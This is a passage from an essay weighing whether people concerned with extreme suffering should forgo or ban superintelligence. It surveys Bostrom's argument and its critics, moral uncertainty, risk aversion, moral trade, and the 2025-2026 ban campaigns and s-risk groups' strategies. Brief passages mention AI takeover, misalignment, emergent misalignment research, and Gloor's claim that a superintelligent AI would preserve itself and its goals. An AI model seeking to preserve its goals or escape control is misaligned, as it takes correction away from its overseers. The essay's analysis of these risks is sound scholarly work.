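The value of q reflects both how bad the terrible years are and how much weight someone gives to suffering. If no number of good years could make up for a year of torture, no chance of torture would be acceptable. If good years after superintelligence were twice as good as ordinary years are now, the limits for large values of q would roughly double. The limits would hardly change if both the good and the terrible outcomes lasted longer, but they would fall sharply if only the terrible one did. If q were 10 and the terrible outcome lasted a million years, the limit would fall from 8% to about 0.01%.

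Nobody has a good estimate of h. It is smaller than the probability of an s-risk in general, because many s-risks would affect only new digital minds. Existing people would be in danger mainly from a sign error in the AI's goals, threats against them, or a cruel ruler who never died. A person with a q of 10 who thinks these dangers add up to 1% would still lose, on average, by forgoing superintelligence.

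However, the sacrifice looks small next to an s-risk. With h at zero, eight billion people would gain an average of 1,220 years each, or about 10^13 years in total. A one-in-a-billion chance that 10^22 digital minds suffer for a year would cancel out this gain if a year of suffering were as bad as an ordinary year is good. This holds only if the misery of new minds counts and the happiness of others can't make up for it. Even then, the conclusion depends on letting a tiny probability decide the matter, which many people consider fanatical.

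### Criticisms of Bostrom's paper

The most common criticism of Bostrom's paper is that it ignores future generations. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while leaving himself able to say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. In online replies to critics, he added that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

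Even a modest concern for future generations would allow a longer wait. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, they could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to about 16%.

Häggström also objects that the paper measures people's welfare and largely ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for the chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because young and old care about each other. This argument doesn't cover concern for people who don't exist yet. A majority vote also wouldn't secure the consent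 of the digital minds that a superintelligence might create.

Another critic noticed that the simple model counts a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certainty that 97% of people die. Under the model, killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would therefore be as good as gambling with everyone's life. Bostrom replied that the model shows under what conditions life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress.

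Several readers complained that the paper gives too little attention to extending lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but noted that it has been slow so far. In the simple model, if ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of less capable AI, could give people alive today an average of 700 more years, the highest acceptable risk of universal death would fall from 97% to 50%. If it could give them the full 1,400 years, they would have no reason to accept any risk unless superintelligence also made their lives better.

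## The argument under mixed views and moral uncertainty

Many people who worry about extreme suffering also want a happy future, and few are sure how to weigh the two. Say a person requires k units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, and superintelligence would add, on average, dH units of happiness and dS units of suffering. That person has reason to forgo superintelligence if k is greater than dH / dS. Nobody knows dH or dS, but an invented example can show which assumptions change the answer.

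### A worked example

The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Outcome | Probability | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence goes well | 60% | 100 | 1 |
| Superintelligence leaves nothing behind | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Superintelligence leads to the worst outcome | 5% | 0 | 200 |
| Baseline future, if nobody builds it | Certain | 2 | 1 |

Building superintelligence produces 0.6 × 100 = 60 units of happiness on average, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.6 units of suffering. Subtracting the baseline gives dH = 58 and dS = 9.6, so forgoing is better if k is greater than 58 / 9.6, or about 6. A classical utilitarian, whose k is 1, would therefore build superintelligence, while someone with a k of 10 would forgo it.

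Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | dH | dS | Forgoing is better if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 9.6 | About 6 |
| The worst outcome has a 1% chance, and nothing is left in the other 4% | 58 | 1.6 | About 36 |
| The baseline contains 5 units of suffering | 58 | 5.6 | About 10 |
| The baseline contains 30 units of happiness | 30 | 9.6 | About 3 |
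| The baseline contains 10.6 or more units of suffering | 58 | Zero or less | No k is high enough |

The worst outcome accounts for 10 of the 10.6 units of suffering, which is why its probability matters so much. Two people with a k of 20 would disagree about superintelligence if one put that probability at 5% and the other at 1%. In the last row, even someone who gives happiness no weight has no reason to forgo superintelligence, and if the baseline's suffering were higher than 10.6, they should want it built.

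### Averaging over moral views

People can also be uncertain about the right exchange rate, k. Suppose you have 80% credence that k is 1 and 20% credence that it is 50. Building is better than forgoing by 58 − 9.6 = 48.4 units if k is 1, and worse by 50 × 9.6 − 58 = 422 units if k is 50.

You could follow the view you find most likely, which would mean building. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue against this rule because it depends on how finely you divide up moral views. If you realised that your 80% credence in classical utilitarianism was spread evenly over five slightly different versions of it, each would have only 16%. The view with 20% would then be the most likely, and you would have to forgo superintelligence, although you had learned nothing that mattered to the decision.

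The rule also ignores how much is at stake on each view. In one of the book's examples, Susan has to choose between three options without knowing whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. One option is fine if it matters and extremely wrong if it doesn't, the reverse is true of another, and the third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan can be certain that it isn't the best.

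The book proposes maximising expected choiceworthiness instead. For each option, you multiply its value according to each moral view by your credence in that view, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Expected utility theory handles uncertainty about facts in this way, and the book argues that moral uncertainty shouldn't be treated differently. Suppose Sophie is sure it is wrong to eat any animal that counts as a person, but isn't sure whether chickens do. She doesn't know whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

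*Moral Uncertainty* also concludes that morally uncertain people should give some priority to relieving suffering. Relieving suffering matters more than creating happiness under some plausible views and equally under others, but it doesn't matter less under any reasonable view. Averaging over these views therefore always gives suffering more weight than happiness, which means an exchange rate above 1.

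Forgoing superintelligence would be a large sacrifice on some views, even though the reasoning above may make it look like the safe choice. In the example, a classical utilitarian would count it as a loss of 48.4 units. Vegetarianism can look safe to someone who doubts that animals matter, because if they don't, a vegetarian has only missed some nicer meals. The book argues that even vegetarianism is less safe than it looks, because some farm animals may have good lives, and on some views it is good to bring such animals into existence. It is harder to say how far above 1 the average exchange rate should be.

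### Why the common scale decides

To average two views, you need to know how a unit of value on one compares with a unit on the other. The view with an exchange rate of 50 can score a future as

happiness − 50 × suffering

or as

happiness / 50 − suffering

Both formulas rank all futures and gambles in the same order, because the second is the first divided by 50. Someone certain of this view could use either. But for someone who averages the view with classical utilitarianism, the answer will depend on which formula they use.

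If the two views agree about how good a unit of happiness is, the average weight on suffering is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8. This is above the threshold of about 6, so forgoing superintelligence would be the better choice.

Now suppose a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views. The average weight on happiness is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/50 = 0.804, and the effective exchange rate is 1 / 0.804, or about 1.24. This is far below 6, so building superintelligence is the better choice.

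You could also choose a scale by assuming that both views see the same difference in value between two particular outcomes. Here are four possible scales, applied to the same example:

| What the two views agree about | Best choice with 20% credence in k = 50 | Forgoing wins if that credence is above |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a unit of happiness | Forgo | About 10% |
| The badness of a unit of suffering | Build | About 85% |
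| The gap between nothing and the best outcome | Forgo | About 5% |
| The gap between the worst outcome and the best | Build | About 79% |

For anyone whose credence in the suffering-focused view is between 10% and 79%, the choice of scale determines whether the argument succeeds. Most people who feel torn about this are probably in that range.

"No Easy Eutopia", by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), finds the same sensitivity in a different example. It compares a cautious option, with a 90% chance of a very good society limited to our solar system, to a bold one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option is much better if the moral views are put on a common scale by assuming they all agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best future, but the bold option is much better if the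 scale comes from comparing the views in pairs.

The essay gives a good reason to reject the last two scales in the table. They depend on how good or bad the most extreme outcomes are, and therefore on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On scales like these, that discovery would have cut the weight of some moral views to less than a billionth of what it had been, which is absurd.

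That leaves the first two scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it plausible that utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians agree about how bad suffering is and disagree about whether happiness can compensate for it. This supports the second scale, which holds the badness of suffering fixed, and so supports building superintelligence in the example. But that scale doesn't suit everyone who gives suffering extra weight. It suits a tranquilist, who thinks other people overrate intense pleasure. Someone who agrees with other people about the value of joy but thinks they badly underrate agony should hold the value of happiness fixed instead.

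The difference is even larger for views on which no amount of happiness can make up for torture. If such a view values happiness as much as classical utilitarianism does, it must count torture as infinitely bad, and even the slightest credence in it determines the overall verdict. This is a form of fanaticism that arises from small credences in moral views instead of small probabilities of outcomes. If the two views instead agree on how bad suffering is, the first view gives happiness no weight. In that case, 20% credence in it and 80% in classical utilitarianism produces an effective exchange rate of 1.25 units of happiness per unit of suffering.

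You might split your credence between the two scales. In a note to *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2019), MacAskill finds it somewhat plausible that the scale with higher stakes would then largely determine the result, but worries that this becomes fanatical when the credence in that scale is very small. Averaging the scales also requires a common scale, as the example shows. If you keep the classical view's numbers fixed and give each scale 50%, the suffering-focused view's verdict averages −215, and forgoing wins narrowly. If you keep the suffering-focused view's numbers fixed instead, the classical view's verdict averages more than 1,200, and building wins easily.

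### Views with more at stake

Greaves and Ord (2017) argue in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly favours the choices recommended by the total view and critical-level views, even for people who find these views unlikely. On the total view, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. On critical-level views, adding a person makes things better only if their welfare is above some positive level.

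Suppose you have 1% credence in the total view and 99% credence that only the eight billion people alive today matter. If a future with 10^20 good lives is at stake, and both views give the same value to each life they count, the total view contributes 10^18 lives to the credence-weighted average, while the other view contributes fewer than 10^10.

This seems to favour building superintelligence, since the total view gives weight to all the happy people it might create, but Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that the stakes can also grow without limit on asymmetric views, which give suffering special importance. Multiplying all the happiness and suffering in the worked example by a billion would strengthen the total view's case for building and the suffering-focused view's case against it by the same factor, so the threshold would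 still be about 6. Large numbers outweigh views that count only people alive today, but they don't settle the dispute between people who care about the future for different reasons.

Critical-level views can also imply that a large future would be bad. The good outcome might be bad on such a view if its 100 units of happiness were spread over an enormous number of barely pleasant lives.

The common scale is less of a problem for uncertainty about the procreation asymmetry, because people on both sides can agree about how bad it is to create someone miserable. Suppose all the happiness and suffering in the example belongs to people who don't exist yet. Someone with credence c in a view that gives that happiness no weight, and the rest in classical utilitarianism, would give it a weight of 1 − c. The effective exchange rate is then 1 / (1 − c), which exceeds 6 only when c is above about 83%.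 Someone evenly split between the two views would have an effective exchange rate of 2 and would build superintelligence.

### A moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a method that needs no common scale. You imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and do whatever it decides after the delegates bargain and vote. With 80 classical utilitarians and 20 delegates whose exchange rate is 50, a vote without bargaining on whether to build superintelligence would go 80 to 20 in favour.

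The majority in such a parliament could ignore every minority. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives the majority a reason to make concessions.

Suppose there is a third option, a slower and safer project. It has a 50% chance of the good outcome instead of 60%, but only a 1% chance of the worst outcome, and otherwise leaves nothing behind. Compared with forgoing superintelligence, the options are worth:

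| Option | If k = 1 | If k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 48.4 | −422 |
| Safer project | 46.5 | −27 |
| An 80% chance of building now and a 20% chance of forgoing | 38.7 | −338 |

If the delegates can't agree, they expect to get the gamble in the last row. Both groups prefer the safer project to that gamble, so all the delegates should vote for the safer project. Each delegate compares the options only by their own values, so nobody has to compare a classical utilitarian's unit of value with anyone else's. Maximising expected choiceworthiness also favours the safer project on both of the main scales, although if the views agree about suffering, the safer project only narrowly beats building now.

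The parliament's decision depends on its agenda and bargaining rules. If nobody can make the project safer, the delegates may have nothing to trade, and the majority will build superintelligence. If 51 of the 100 delegates were suffering-focused, the parliament would forgo it in the same circumstances.

### Risk aversion

So far, every calculation has weighted each outcome by its probability. Some philosophers think a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

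Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. You start with the value of the worst outcome and add each successive improvement, multiplied by r(p), a function of the probability p of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which makes a 50% chance of an improvement count as 25%. For Sheila, the second reserve would then be worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 species, about half as much as the first.

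In the superintelligence example, r(p) = p² changes the weights as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 60% | 0.6² = 36% |
| Nothing left | 35% | 0.95² − 0.6² = 54.25% |
| Worst outcome | 5% | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% |

Building superintelligence is now worth 0.36 × (100 − k) − 0.0975 × 200k, or 36 − 19.86k. The baseline is certain, so it is still worth 2 − k. Forgoing superintelligence is better if k is above 34 / 18.86, or about 1.8. A classical utilitarian would still build it, but someone who gave suffering twice the weight of happiness would not. With r(p) = p³, even the classical utilitarian would forgo it.

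This comparison treats the baseline as certain, which makes it look better than it is. If the baseline's one unit of suffering came from a 1% chance of 100 units, the threshold would be about 1.9, which is hardly different. A much riskier baseline would raise the threshold further.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are open to Buchak's theory and say that if it is right for uncertainty about facts, it is right for moral uncertainty too. Using the theory wouldn't necessarily change the verdict. If you applied r(p) = p² to the outcomes and then averaged the two moral views on the scale that holds suffering fixed, the effective exchange rate of 1.24 would be below 1.8, so you would still build.

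### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew uses the same theory to argue that people who care most about the long-term future might have to hasten human extinction. In the main model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of bliss and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally intense misery. The other possibilities are extinction within a century and a future that is good but much less valuable than the blissful one. A donor can fund a charity that slightly lowers the chance of extinction or one that slightly raises it.

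Bliss is a hundred times more likely than misery, so on an ordinary average the donor should help prevent extinction. If the donor is moderately cautious and uses r(p) = p^1.5, the weight on bliss falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, because bliss is the best outcome and very unlikely. The weight on misery rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. Misery then counts almost five times as much as bliss, so the donor should pay to hasten extinction.

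Pettigrew then argues that even a donor who isn't cautious should choose cautiously for others. In his example, eight hikers are roped together on a mountain, and the leader can either go on, risking serious injury to everyone, or turn back. Five would want to go on and three to turn back, but the leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a choice might harm people, the preferences of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too.

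The argument applies even more naturally to forgoing superintelligence, which would remove the chance of both extremes without killing anyone. However, the conclusion about extinction depends on details of the model. With r(p) = p^1.5, it fails if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. It also fails quickly if both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future there is. Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction and expects many readers to treat the argument as a reason to reject its moral premises.

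### Objections to using risk aversion

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. They suggest a simpler reason for the hikers to turn back, which is that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains cases that Pettigrew's principle handles badly, such as a patient who agrees to a risky operation that is worth it on average. We don't need to know how cautious the patient generally is, because they have consented. The lack of consent may still count against building superintelligence, as it does in Knutsson's argument about exposing future people to risk.

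The choice can also affect how cautious future people are. Suppose you could have a child now, who would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would be sure of a moderately good life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever you choose, the child's attitude to risk will favour the other choice, because the cautious child would favour the sure outcome and the risk-loving child would favour the gamble. Superintelligence would make this problem much worse, since the designers of digital minds might be able to give those minds any attitude to risk.

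A more practical objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that, however cautious you are, it is better to achieve any given reduction in the chance of misery by making good futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. Trying to cause extinction, for example by preparing for a great war, could also make a miserable future more likely if some people survived. Forgoing superintelligence mostly avoids this danger, but the first objection still applies. If people could lower the chance of the worst outcome from 5% to 1% without forgoing superintelligence, as in the safer project, the threshold with r(p) = p² would rise to about 7, even though the good outcome was less likely.

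Risk aversion and concern about suffering can also lead to opposite choices. In an example by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, there is a 30% chance that civilisations on Earth and on one other planet all become dystopias, and a 70% chance that they all become utopias. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait and have a 50% chance of developing a way to stop civilisation from arising on the other planet, before dying out anyway. Waiting halves the expected suffering there. But with r(p) = p², and with dystopia as bad as utopia is good, dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, because waiting makes the best outcome less likely and the rule heavily discounts unlikely improvements. A person who was merely risk-averse would therefore choose to die out now, even though someone who wanted to prevent suffering would wait. Similarly, a risk-averse person might refuse to build a superintelligence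 that was likely to reduce suffering on average.

### When happiness has an upper limit

The formula dH − k × dS treats a thousand happy planets as a thousand times better than one. Many people find this hard to accept, and some philosophers prefer views on which there is a limit to how good a future can be. "No Easy Eutopia" shows that such views can be extremely sensitive to suffering, depending on whether they score goods and bads jointly or separately.

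Suppose x units of good have a value of x / (x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it as x grows, and x units of bad have a value of −x / (x + 1). One future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another contains 5 units of good and none of bad.

| Future | Scored jointly | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

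Joint scoring subtracts the bad from the good first, so one unit of bad hardly matters in a future with a lot of good, whereas separate scoring counts the first unit of bad in full, however much good there is. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a civilisation that has spread to 10^22 stars and in which one part in 10^22, or one star's worth, is bad. Under separate scoring, that is enough to destroy more than half of the value the civilisation could have achieved, provided that the view treats goods and bads symmetrically and that a wonderful society around a single star is already at least halfway to the upper limit on value.

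Scoring happiness and suffering separately can favor forgoing superintelligence even without a high exchange rate. Suppose the value of happiness has a limit, as above, but each further unit of suffering is as bad as the one before. In the worked example, the happiness from building is worth 0.6 × 100/101, or about 0.59, while the baseline's happiness is worth 2/3, or about 0.67. Building also brings more suffering, so forgoing is better however little weight suffering gets. This result depends on how low the limit is. With a very high limit, the results would be close to the original formula's.

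Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that views limiting the value of happiness are more plausible if they score goods and bads separately and set no limit on how bad things can get. With a limit on badness, a world could be so bad that adding any amount of torture in return for a small joy would count as an improvement. Joint scoring also has the strange result that, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one wonderful society around a single star could change the future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal.

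These views have another problem. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, what happens on Earth makes too small a difference for the limit to matter much. The limit matters only if it applies to the difference humanity makes, and views of that kind can prefer one option even when another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value in the universe. Anyone who uses separate scoring to argue against superintelligence has to accept this odd result.

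### Moral trade

People with different values can sometimes make a deal that each considers an improvement, which is called moral trade. Unlike the bargaining in a moral parliament, it takes place between real people. In the example, classical utilitarians would lose only 1.9 units by choosing the safer project over building now, while people with an exchange rate of 50 would gain 395 by their own standards. Those people could therefore agree to stop campaigning for a ban if the classical utilitarians agreed to build more safely.

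Whether they would make this deal depends on how likely the campaign for a ban is to succeed. Classical utilitarians should prefer the deal if the campaign has more than about a 4% chance of stopping superintelligence permanently, since 46.5 is then more than they can expect without the deal. People with an exchange rate of 50 should prefer it if that chance is less than about 94%. People who give happiness no weight should accept it if the chance is less than about 84%, because the safer project adds 1.5 units of suffering instead of 9.6.

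The same kind of trade could continue after people build superintelligence. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that a minority who care about doing what is best might bargain for much of what they value, even if most people have other aims. People who care mainly about suffering could give up resources in return for a rule against creating minds that suffer. Those who want to fill galaxies with happy people might lose little by accepting it.

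Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could cancel the gains from trade or even leave the world worse than if no one had bargained. People who care most about suffering would be the obvious targets of these threats. Trade also requires both sides to trust the agreement. If a company promised to build superintelligence safely and then broke its promise once opposition had faded, the people who gave up their campaign would have lost their best chance of stopping it.

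## Why many suffering-focused strategists prefer shaping AI to banning it

The main organisations that work on s-risks study how advanced AI might cause suffering and try to get its developers to build it differently, instead of focusing on a ban. Their reasons are mostly about what a few dozen people can achieve, and some date from a time when hardly any politicians were talking about a ban.

### The campaign for a ban in 2026

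In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) says the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

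In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out how governments could enforce something similar. The institute has warned about extinction from AI for many years. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt might last for decades, but it would end once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will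 for such an agreement.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a delay in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The slowdown is mild, since only 8% of Americans in the scenario still do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

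Legislators took up the idea of a ban in September 2026. Perrigo reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom (*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Later that month, Barrett described a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On the same day, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). World leaders at the United Nations called for more coordination that week. Aguirre welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026). No binding ban was in force by December 2026.

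Sanders's bill is the closest of these to forgoing superintelligence, since the other plans would let people build it eventually. But the campaign as a whole is based on fears of extinction and loss of control. Scher and colleagues say their main concerns are misalignment and an AI takeover, and they don't include astronomical suffering among the other dangers they list, such as war and unemployment. The Future of Life Institute's announcement also warns of extinction and lost freedoms. One signatory, the evangelical leader Walter Kim, mentions suffering, but as something AI could relieve.

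A ban that ended once scientists had solved the control problem would leave in place the s-risks that come from human values.

### What suffering-focused groups and writers say

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* says that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers, so the Center's main goal that year was to build expertise and working relationships with these groups. It also considered studying how models acquire their personalities and how they behave in long interactions with one another. For 2026, Cook writes that the Center plans to turn its ideas on safe Pareto improvements into practical requests to AI companies, and to work out when its own projects might do more harm than good.

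Neither plan mentions a pause or a ban. The Center's staff could still hope that a ban succeeds and think that other people are better placed to campaign for it. Campaigning would be awkward for the Center, because its strategy relies on the goodwill of companies whose main business a ban would end.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* gives arguments on both sides. AI might soon let harmful values dominate the future, so people should try to steer it while they can. But economic and strategic pressures drive its development, and a small group of altruists may be unable to change much. The Center's only comment on pausing AI is that the idea is popular and raises difficult questions. It suggests giving AI serious attention without letting it crowd out everything else, and favours research on neglected subjects such as artificial suffering and worst-case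 AI safety, which aims to keep AI failures from causing extreme suffering.

In its 2026 proposal for suffering-focused AI governance, the Center asks whether policies that other people support for reasons such as national security would also reduce suffering, and how to change them if they wouldn't. Someone could apply this approach to a ban by asking, for instance, whether the conditions for lifting it should cover the treatment of animals and digital minds.

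Vinding, who has the most explicit view, doubts that campaigning for a pause is among the best ways to reduce suffering. This is partly because most realistic pauses don't seem clearly beneficial, and partly because other work looks more promising, such as worst-case AI safety and persuading more people to prioritize s-risks. Vinding also considers most pause advocates overconfident, but isn't opposed to campaigning for a pause and thinks a reasonable person could decide to do it, depending on their values and their judgement of the facts. These remarks don't directly address a permanent ban.

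People who prefer shaping AI to banning it can still want it developed more slowly. Tomasik would encourage governments to spend less on AI research, and he has argued elsewhere that people who want to reduce suffering should try to calm the race between developers, so that developers take fewer risks and have more time to prevent suffering. Gloor has focused on influencing the design of AI systems, and has urged alignment researchers to spend some time on s-risks because they understand those systems best.

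### Where a small group's effort goes furthest

Suppose a group can either campaign for a permanent ban or work on the design of advanced AI. Let b be the probability of an effective ban without the group's help, and p the amount by which its campaign would raise that probability. Let r be the share of dS, the suffering that superintelligence is expected to add, that its design work would remove if people did build superintelligence. The campaign then prevents p × dS, and the design work prevents (1 − b) × r × dS. If dS is positive, the design work prevents more suffering when

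**(1 − b) × r > p**

The amount of expected suffering scales the value of both kinds of work equally, so believing that s-risks are enormous doesn't help anyone choose between them. If the chance of a ban is 10% and design work would remove a thousandth of the expected suffering, campaigning for a ban is better only if the group can raise that chance by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

A group as small as the Center on Long-Term Risk, which was trying to raise $400,000 for 2026, would have difficulty influencing whether superintelligence is banned. The Future of Life Institute has at least 35 full-time staff and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. A few more people would probably make little difference to that campaign, but they would noticeably enlarge the very small field of research on shaping AI to prevent astronomical suffering.

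However, neglected research isn't necessarily effective. Gloor admits that influencing s-risks means predicting events so far ahead that the reasons to expect success are very fragile. The research could also make things worse, which would make r negative. Nobody has a good estimate of p or r, so the inequality mostly shows what the two sides disagree about.

A suffering-focused group might also bring something new to the campaign for a ban. *AI doomers should raise hell* suggests asking leaders for their "P(suffering)" as well as their "P(doom)". If that persuaded people other campaigners couldn't reach, p would be larger than you would expect from the group's size.

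People who also value happiness have another reason to prefer design work, because a permanent ban gives up the good futures along with the bad ones. In the worked example with invented numbers, a ban is 38 units better than building superintelligence for someone with an exchange rate of 10. Reducing the chance of the worst outcome from 5% to 1%, without changing the chance of the good outcome, is 80 units better. A ban is better than this reduction only for people whose exchange rate is above about 36.

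### Whether someone will build it anyway

Some strategists doubt that anyone can prevent superintelligence. Tomasik thinks digital intelligence will almost inevitably far surpass biological humans at some point if technology keeps progressing. He thinks AI may be like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries can't give up because they are in an arms race. According to Axios' *First look*, *AI 2040* also argues that people can slow superintelligence but not stop it.

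If superintelligence is coming anyway, its first goals matter a great deal. Lukas Gloor argues in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that an AI smarter than humans would probably be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals. Influencing those goals during development could therefore have lasting effects, which Gloor thinks makes the distant future a little easier to influence.

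The risk of collapse is a good argument against relying on a permanent ban, which has to hold every year. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, a ban would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. The argument is much weaker against a ban of twenty or thirty years. A temporary ban could also give researchers more time to find out how to prevent sign errors or threats. If nobody used the time that way, the ban would mostly postpone the danger.

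Supporters of slowing AI answer that people have escaped arms races before. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union removed missiles from Turkey and Cuba and later agreed to limit their nuclear weapons, despite deep hostility. Those agreements are encouraging, but they left both countries with thousands of warheads. A ban on superintelligence has to prevent every such system from being built, because a single one could cause an s-risk.

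### How a failed or partial ban could backfire

Campaigners may ask for a global ban and get something much weaker. *We're not ready* warns that advocacy might produce a pause in only some countries, and that many researchers would then move to the others. Governments might also restrict large training runs while letting people continue to improve algorithms and build more chips.

A ban in one country would delay superintelligence only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere would probably give them a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

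Extra competitors particularly worry people who expect s-risks to come from conflict. If a partial ban held back the leaders long enough for five developers to reach superintelligence at around the same time instead of two, the number of pairs that could threaten each other would rise from one to ten. *AI 2040* could raise a similar problem even if it worked as intended, since it spreads advanced AI across several companies and countries. That makes it harder for a cruel ruler to take control of everything, but it also means more parties have to reach agreements.

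Vinding refers readers to a 2023 essay in which Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably do harm. She worries partly about the computing power that would build up during a pause. If chips kept improving as they had between 2006 and 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. The sudden jump in AI ability when the pause ended would give safety researchers less time to correct mistakes, and it could lead to preventive war.

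Belrose also expects a pause to favour careless developers. Illegal laboratories would probably pay less attention to safety than legal ones, and the researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to move abroad. This is clearly bad if the main danger is extinction, but the effect on suffering is harder to predict. A careless developer might not try to give an AI human values, which would make a near miss less likely. But such a developer would also be less likely to notice a flipped sign or protect digital workers.

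Her third objection is that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on capable models, and a pause would leave them with old ones. Research on emergent misalignment partly supports this, because the best-known experiments used a model that OpenAI released after Belrose wrote. But other researchers later found the same effect in a much smaller model, which they could still have studied under a ban on larger ones.

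### The reply from supporters of a global moratorium

Many of these objections don't apply to a moratorium that covers the whole world. In the 2025 symposium on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic suggested that a pause would give more groups time to build advanced AI, which could make s-risks from conflict more likely. A supporter replied that a real pause would include a global taboo, so that as few people worked on artificial general intelligence as now work on eugenics.

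The critic answered that companies and countries could still build power plants and data centres, and would all be ready to compete when the moratorium ended. The supporter said it would end only when the world agreed to accept whatever risk remained, and that the great powers, if they backed the agreement, could enforce it against a smaller country that left. When the critic asked whether we could trust the world to judge s-risks correctly, the supporter said no, but thought the situation would still be far better than today's.

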